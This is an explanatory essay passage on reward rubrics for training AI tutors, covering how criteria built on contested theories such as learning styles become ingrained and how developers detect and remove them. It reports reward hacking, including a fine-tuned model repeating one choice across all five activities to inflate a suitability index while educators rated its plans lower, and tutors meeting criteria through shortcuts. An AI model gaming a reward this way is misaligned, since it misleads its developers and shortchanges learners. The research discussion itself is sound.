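Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, show why looking at trained models matters. They built an index from -1 to +1 that separately scores how well each activity in a tutor's five-activity plan suits a learner. They took 30 learners for whom Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans had scored worst, then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on choices that maximized the index. The average score for these learners rose from 0.05 with Gemini's plans to 0.42 with the fine-tuned model's, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know what had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.

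The fine-tuned model had learned to repeat the same choices in all five activities. This maximizes the index because the choice that scores best in one activity scores best in all of them. Educators noticed the repetition. Part of the drop in ratings may have another cause, since the explanations in the new plans were also more generic and no educator rated the untrained Qwen model's plans. But the ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same, so the educators had not become stricter.

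Human raters can catch a fault that an automatic score misses, but only if they recognize it as one. Teachers who believe in learning styles probably wouldn't mark a tutor down for tailoring lessons to them, so the checkpoint test counts a specific behavior instead of asking for a general rating. Its main drawback is that the developer has to pay for at least part of a training run before learning anything. The test may also miss a model that brings up learning styles only when nobody has mentioned them, so some of the questions should leave them out.

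### Finding beliefs that nobody named

Every test except the first requires someone to suspect a particular theory, and reading every criterion won't reveal a belief that exists only in raters' choices. Research on biased reward models often has a similar limit. For instance, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five style biases that its authors chose in advance, such as a preference for long answers or many paragraphs. A list of style biases would not include a belief about teaching.

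Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find preferences without listing them first. It starts with pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one, and has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active in any pair.
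2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. A second model checks whether the description fits other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, taking length into account.

Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. On LMArena, a website where users choose between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In another dataset, raters favored practical steps over advice about mindset by 17 points. The method can detect this preference but can't show whether it is a matter of taste or reflects a belief about what helps people change.

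If a developer applied this method to teachers' choices between tutoring answers, one of the features might be "matches the explanation to the student's learning style". Someone would still have to recognize this as a disputed theory and check the evidence. The method could also miss the belief, because with only 32 features, a habit that appears in few pairs may not get its own feature. And if both answers in every pair invoke learning styles, the method can't show whether teachers prefer answers that do. The results are also correlations, so a feature may only accompany what the teachers actually liked.

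Several other methods work in a similar way:

- *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) condenses people's choices into written principles, which a developer can read in the same way as a rubric.
- *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for features that predict the preferred answer. It found several known biases without being told to look for them, and reports that one set of math comparisons rewards a didactic opening over correctness.
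- *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's choices and filters them with counterfactual tests. Six possible biases remained, including features that may make an answer seem more professional or credible without improving it.
- Nick and Lily, in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, compare the outputs of different models. They found that Grok 4 is more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions. The same comparison between early and late checkpoints could reveal a new teaching habit that nobody had thought to count.

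None of these projects reports finding a contested folk theory. They mostly found preferences about tone, format and refusals, partly because they studied general conversations. Tutoring data would be a better place to look. The most promising approach is to use one of these projects' methods to suggest candidate theories, then test each one with controlled pairs and check its premise against the research.

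### Measuring the real outcome

Only a test of what pupils can do after tutoring shows directly whether a tutor's habits help. Such a test can also catch a harmful belief that nobody suspected, because pupils will learn less even if no one knows why. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tutors, found that evidence of human learning is much scarcer than judgments of teaching quality. There is especially little evidence on whether pupils remember what they learned or can apply it to new problems. The studies with human learners do show that AI tutors can improve learning under some conditions.

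Asking students whether a tutor was helpful is easier than measuring whether they learned, but it doesn't measure the same thing. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) collected 2,915 ratings of one version of an AI tutor from 639 students and explicitly does not claim that the ratings reflect learning.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI tool that assists human tutors and recorded whether students mastered their mathematics topics, a closer measure of learning. Students whose tutors had lower ratings gained the most, with mastery rising by 9 percentage points. This result supports the tool as a whole, but doesn't show which of its behaviors helped.

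Researchers could test the learning-styles criterion by randomly assigning pupils to a tutor trained with it or to one trained without it. A third tutor, which offers pictures to everyone, would show whether any benefit came from the pictures or from matching lessons to pupils' supposed learning styles. All the pupils would then take the same test without help, and take it again some weeks later.

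The number of pupils depends on the size of the effect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

pupils, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. If matching helped as much as Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger estimated (0.31), about 160 pupils per group would be enough. If the effect were 0.04, as in the review by Hattie and O'Leary, each group would need about 9,800. A small study that finds no difference therefore can't rule out a small benefit, though it can show that a large one is unlikely.

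Few developers could run such a trial for every criterion. A trial makes most sense when the criterion affects many conversations, strongly influences the reward and rests on a premise that existing reviews have not settled. The results of a diet or a corporate strategy may take years to appear, so developers will usually have to rely on existing research and on tests of the judge and the policy in those cases.

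## Correcting the rubric and the model

A developer who finds that a criterion rests on a weak premise can rewrite or delete it in minutes. Correcting a model already trained on that criterion takes more work, because editing the rubric does not undo what the model has learned.

### Rewriting three criteria

A rewritten criterion can reward a result that someone can observe, or an accurate account of the evidence, instead of the theory.

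| Field | Original criterion | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Adapts to the student's learning style | By the end of the conversation, the student solves a new problem without help |
| Nutrition | Explains that breakfast is the most important meal of the day | If asked how much breakfast matters, says that research hasn't settled whether it matters more than other meals |
| Management | Recommends the investment that the BCG matrix favors | Recommends the investment with the higher net present value and lists the assumptions behind each forecast |

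All three can still go wrong. A tutor could meet the education criterion by working through 6 ÷ ½ and then setting 8 ÷ ½, which the student can solve by doubling without understanding why. A developer can prevent this by choosing the final problems in advance. The student's behavior is harder to control. Training needs thousands of conversations, so a language model would probably have to play the student. If that model has absorbed the theory of learning styles, its "visual learner" may solve the problem only after seeing a diagram, so training would again reward the tutor for following the theory.

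The nutrition criterion could teach a model to call everything inconclusive, including settled questions such as whether abdominal exercises burn belly fat, so the training set also needs questions that deserve a firm answer. The general statement about breakfast could mislead someone who takes insulin, for whom skipping a meal can be dangerous.

The management criterion works well for Digits and Sunbars because the case supplies the costs and returns. In most consulting tasks the model has to forecast them, and it can make almost any project look best by assuming high sales. A list of assumptions helps a careful reader notice this, but an AI judge may award the points just because the list is there.

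### Four other edits

A developer can also delete a criterion, reverse its sign, make it depend on the user's request, or keep a record of the evidence for it.

| Edit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the learning-style item | Leaves a learned habit in place |
| Reverse the sign | Subtract 2 points for adapting to the student's learning style | Can penalize helpful pictures |
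| Make conditional | "If the student asks for a picture, provides one" | Never challenges the theory |
| Rate and date | Record the premise, the strength of the evidence and the next review | Has no effect until someone acts on the rating |

Reversing the sign replaces one unsupported premise with another, because neither estimate (0.31 or 0.04) shows that matching makes teaching worse. A judge might also penalize a tutor for drawing a bar for a self-described visual learner, even if the tutor chose the bar only because halves are easy to count. Penalizing a tutor for telling the student that she learns better when lessons match her style is easier to defend, because the evidence doesn't support that claim.

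The conditional version of the criterion assumes only that users want what they ask for. It needs careful wording because "I am a visual learner" is not quite a request for a picture, and a judge that treats it as one is in effect still applying the old criterion.

An evidence record for the learning-style item could contain the matching hypothesis, the two estimates, a rating of very low certainty and a review date a year away. The developer would then need a rule that connects the rating to the reward, such as excluding every criterion rated below a set level. Lowering a criterion's weight instead may achieve little, as with the GRADE ratings proposed for health rubrics, because GRPO can cancel the reduction. For some subjects, a scheduled review also comes too late. A developer who reviewed nutrition criteria every June would have rewarded the old advice on milk for five months after the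 US guidelines changed. The record should therefore name events that trigger an early review, such as a new guideline or a large trial.

For the tutoring rubric, it is probably best to delete the learning-style item, add the conditional one and keep the record. Without the record, the next expert or model to write a tutoring rubric may put the old item back.

### Why the habit outlasts the criterion

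In the tutoring example, the optimal policy under the 2-point item invoked the student's learning style in about 90% of its answers, up from 25%. Suppose the developer deletes the item after training has reached that point, then continues training. In a typical group of eight answers, seven now invoke the learning style. All eight explain the division correctly, so they all earn 10/10 and every advantage is zero. The reward now neither encourages nor discourages the habit.

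Groups with some wrong explanations provide a signal about the explanations. But if correct answers are equally common with and without the learning style, the reward on average favors neither including it nor leaving it out.

The KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, can weaken the habit. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy has the same probabilities as the reference model, so the result depends on which model the developer uses as the reference. If it is the original model, the share of answers that invoke the learning style should return to 25%. But a developer who starts a new stage of training will often use the current model, which already has the habit. The table applies the same simplified formula as before, with β = 0.05 and answers that are otherwise equally good.

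| What happens to the 2 points | Share at the optimum, original model as reference | Share at the optimum, trained model as reference | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still reward the learning style | 90% | over 99% | Rises toward 100% |
| Deleted | 25% | 90% | No pressure in either direction |
| Reward doing without it | 1% | 25% | Falls toward 0% |

A strong penalty can also keep the model from learning much, as it did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

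### Rewarding answers that do without the theory

To make the habit less common, the reward has to favor answers that don't use the theory. If only one answer in the group of eight leaves out the learning style and earns the 2 points for doing so, its advantage is +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each.

This only works if the policy produces such an answer. When it invokes the learning style 90% of the time, all eight answers do so in 43% of groups, and those groups provide no signal. At 99%, this happens in 92% of groups. A developer who notices the habit late may therefore have to supply good answers instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. An instruction to correct unsupported assumptions worked well for Richter and colleagues. The developer could generate answers with that instruction, then train the model to give them without it.

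The choice of prompts matters as much as the criterion. Suppose the developer rewards answers to the self-described visual learner for leaving out the words "because you are a visual learner". The tutor could drop the phrase and still give pictures only to students who call themselves visual. Matching is a pattern across students, but GRPO compares answers to one student at a time. A better training set would include the same question from a self-described visual learner, a self-described auditory learner and a student who mentions no style, and the rubric would give 2 points for a clear drawing in every case. The tutor would then have to ignore the theory to earn the points with the auditory learner, and the visual learner would still get a drawing.

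This arithmetic doesn't give the number of training steps a real model would need. Mahmoud and colleagues and the CHERRL experiments compared models trained on better and worse rewards, which doesn't show what happens when a developer repairs the reward partway through. If the budget allows, returning to a checkpoint from before the habit formed and training again with the new rubric is more reliable. If the training uses a reward model, as EduAlign does, the developer also needs to retrain that model, because it will otherwise keep rewarding what it learned from the old rubric.

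Correcting people's beliefs doesn't always improve their reasoning. In *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning*, Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024) told students and teachers which statements about learning were false, and later asked them to judge the statements again, along with everyday scenarios. In one scenario, a student who considers himself a kinesthetic learner decides to move around and chew gum while reading his textbook. The feedback corrected beliefs in both groups, but only the students became better at judging the scenarios. Models don't learn as people do, but the chatbots in the study by Richter and colleagues similarly rejected myths and still acted on them. Tests of a corrected tutor should therefore include requests that assume the theory, as well as direct questions about it.

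### Leaving out criteria at random

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. They graded all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The method needs one extra line of code and no additional calls to the judge.

The table shows the average scores that the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the eight-billion-parameter model late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

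| Share of criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

In two smaller models, the gains ranged from zero to 5.3 points. Removing 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the score by half a point, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Most settings had only one run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

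Peak scores hardly changed in medicine, where the best checkpoint reached 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria removed. The method mostly slows the decline after the peak. This is useful because finding the peak requires repeated grading by a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the one used for training.

Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works because no shortcut earns points at every step. An opening summary that earns points for being "well organized" earns nothing when that criterion is dropped, but an answer that is better in many ways still scores well under most versions of the rubric. They treat this explanation as an intuition that their experiments don't establish.

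Their algebra also shows why dropout can't separate true premises from false ones. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, let *u* be an answer's advantage under the full rubric, and *u*(*m*) its advantage when a random selection *m* of the criteria remains. If each criterion has probability *f* of removal, then

$$\mathbb{E}_m[u(m)]=(1-f)\,u$$

Dropout shrinks the average advantage by the same factor whatever the criteria are about. It also adds noise, most when an answer's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Neither effect depends on whether a criterion's premise is true.

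The tutoring rubric has four criteria, and at least three must remain, so dropout could remove only one at a time. The learning-style item would be absent from a quarter of the steps. In the original group, where all eight explanations are correct, the answers tie without it. In the other three quarters of the steps, the two answers that invoke the learning style still get an advantage of +1.73 each. Their average advantage falls to +1.30, so the policy would pick up the habit more slowly. Dropout would equally slow learning from a sound criterion in the same position.

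Dropout is less likely to remove a theory completely when it appears in several criteria. If two criteria both reward matching and dropout removes each half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues address this repetition with Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Block Dropout can't assess premises either, but its groups could help a human reviewer find every criterion that relies on the same premise.

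### Who decides what is contested

Someone has to decide whether a criterion's premise is too contested to keep, and developers have no special authority on teaching or diet. One alternative is to consult the public. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe September 2025 changes to its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and attribute some of them to public input. Consultation suits questions of value, such as how much choice a pupil should have. It is a poor way to find out whether matching lessons to learning styles helps pupils learn, because 93% of British teachers in the 2012 survey would have voted to keep the learning-style item.

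Researchers who review trials are better judges of that question. But a government's nutrition advice can depart from what its own scientific advisers recommend, and there is no comparable body to consult on management. Developers could publish each important premise with its evidence, so that outsiders can challenge the decision to use it.

Developers don't have to prove a theory false before they stop rewarding it. Weak evidence for it is reason enough not to train a model to apply it to thousands of people. But they should treat untested premises differently from those that researchers have tested repeatedly without finding good support. Otherwise, critics could object that few ordinary teaching habits have ever been through a randomized trial, so a strict standard would leave a tutoring rubric with little beyond factual accuracy. A developer could keep "asks the student to explain her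 reasoning" provisionally, with a review date, and still delete the learning-style item.

### A teacher asks for a visual activity

Teachers may reasonably worry that a corrected model will lecture them. Suppose a teacher writes, "Make a picture activity on dividing fractions for my visual learners. The others can use the textbook."

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The main value is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An August update had already clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

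The October text also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage, which describes the model as "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise information that could change the user's mind, but the user makes the decision.

A reply that fits these rules would provide the picture activity, then add a sentence such as "You could give this to the whole class, since research hasn't shown that sorting pupils by learning style helps them learn." This is worth adding because the other pupils would otherwise miss a useful picture. Quietly rewriting the activity for the whole class would override the teacher, and opening with three paragraphs on neuromyths would waste the teacher's time. If the teacher had only asked for a visual activity,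 there would be nothing to correct.

A training rubric could reward this restraint by giving 8 points for a usable activity and 2 for the short note, and subtracting 2 for a lecture. It should also cover requests for visual activities that don't mention learning styles, and subtract points there for any comment on the theory. Otherwise, the model could learn to add the note whenever a teacher asks for a picture.

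The Spec leaves some room for disagreement. Newsroom America reports that "care", another of the five values, includes following relevant professional norms, and teaching to learning styles is such a norm in many schools. An older version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, called for fair representation of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources". Applied to learning styles, this could produce false balance, because many published papers present the theory favorably without testing it properly. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new Spec's examples because their answers are too obvious to guide a model in difficult cases. The teacher's request would be a more useful example, since the reply has to satisfy both faithfulness and honesty.

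Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and less on rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic also counts needless caveats and unrequested lecturing as failures. This guidance leads to much the same reply to the teacher's request. The point about official bodies matters more for the new US advice on dairy.

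Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model learns it. If a tutoring rubric still gives 2 points for matching the lesson to a learning style, training rewards the model for leaving the theory of learning styles unchallenged, even if that contradicts the company's public documents.

### If today's consensus is wrong

Better trials than those in Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's meta-analysis may eventually show that matching teaching to students' learning styles helps in some settings. A model trained to reject learning styles would then confidently give bad advice.

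This risk is a reason to delete the item rather than reverse its sign. Deleting it before training gives up the chance to teach a useful habit, but doesn't train the model to avoid that habit. The risk is also a reason to write criteria about the state of the evidence. After a surprising trial, "Says that learning styles are a myth" would have to be removed, while "Describes the research on learning styles accurately" would still be a sound criterion, although the judge would need an updated summary of the research to apply it.

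A review should specify in advance what evidence would change the decision. For the learning-style item, that could be two large randomized trials in which visual learners do better with diagrams and auditory learners do better by listening. Even then, the developer should restore the item only for the subjects and age groups that the trials covered.
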